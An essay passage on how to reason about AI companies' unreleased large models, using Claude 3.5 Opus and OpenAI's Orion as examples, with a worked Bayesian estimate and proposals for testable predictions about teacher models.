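An appeal to unseen models can explain almost any public record, so someone who always accepts that explanation is no longer learning from the evidence. If small models improve, they can credit a hidden teacher model, and if small models don't improve, they can say the company is saving its best work for later. If a large model goes on sale and disappoints, they can say the company kept an even better one.

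The absence of Claude 3.5 Opus may be slight evidence that the model was disappointing. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Anthropic would keep a very successful Opus private because of its cost, and a 90% chance that it would keep a disappointing one private. These numbers are invented, but the second should be higher because a company has more reason to sell a good model than a bad one. Someone who started with even odds should then raise the probability of disappointment from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. That's a small change, but as long as the second number is higher, the model's absence can't be evidence that it was very successful.

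Outsiders can eventually check some predictions about unreleased models. In November 2024, one of Bloomberg's sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion before early 2025, and that was right. When Orion came out as GPT-4.5, outsiders could also look at whether it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, as reported. Understanding AI read SemiAnalysis as hinting that OpenAI was using Orion to train smaller models instead of releasing it. OpenAI may well have used Orion that way, but it released the model within three months.

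To be useful, a claim about a hidden large model would need to include roughly when customers will get a model of that class, at what price, and on which tests it will beat a smaller model with similar training. If the claim is that the large model served as a teacher for a smaller one, it should also include a prediction that the two make the same mistakes. Li's comparison of wrong answers to obscure questions could test this if the developer gave the public access to the teacher. Anthropic could settle much of the argument about Claude 3.5 Opus by publishing a few old benchmark scores and saying whether "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in Amodei's essay meant both versions.
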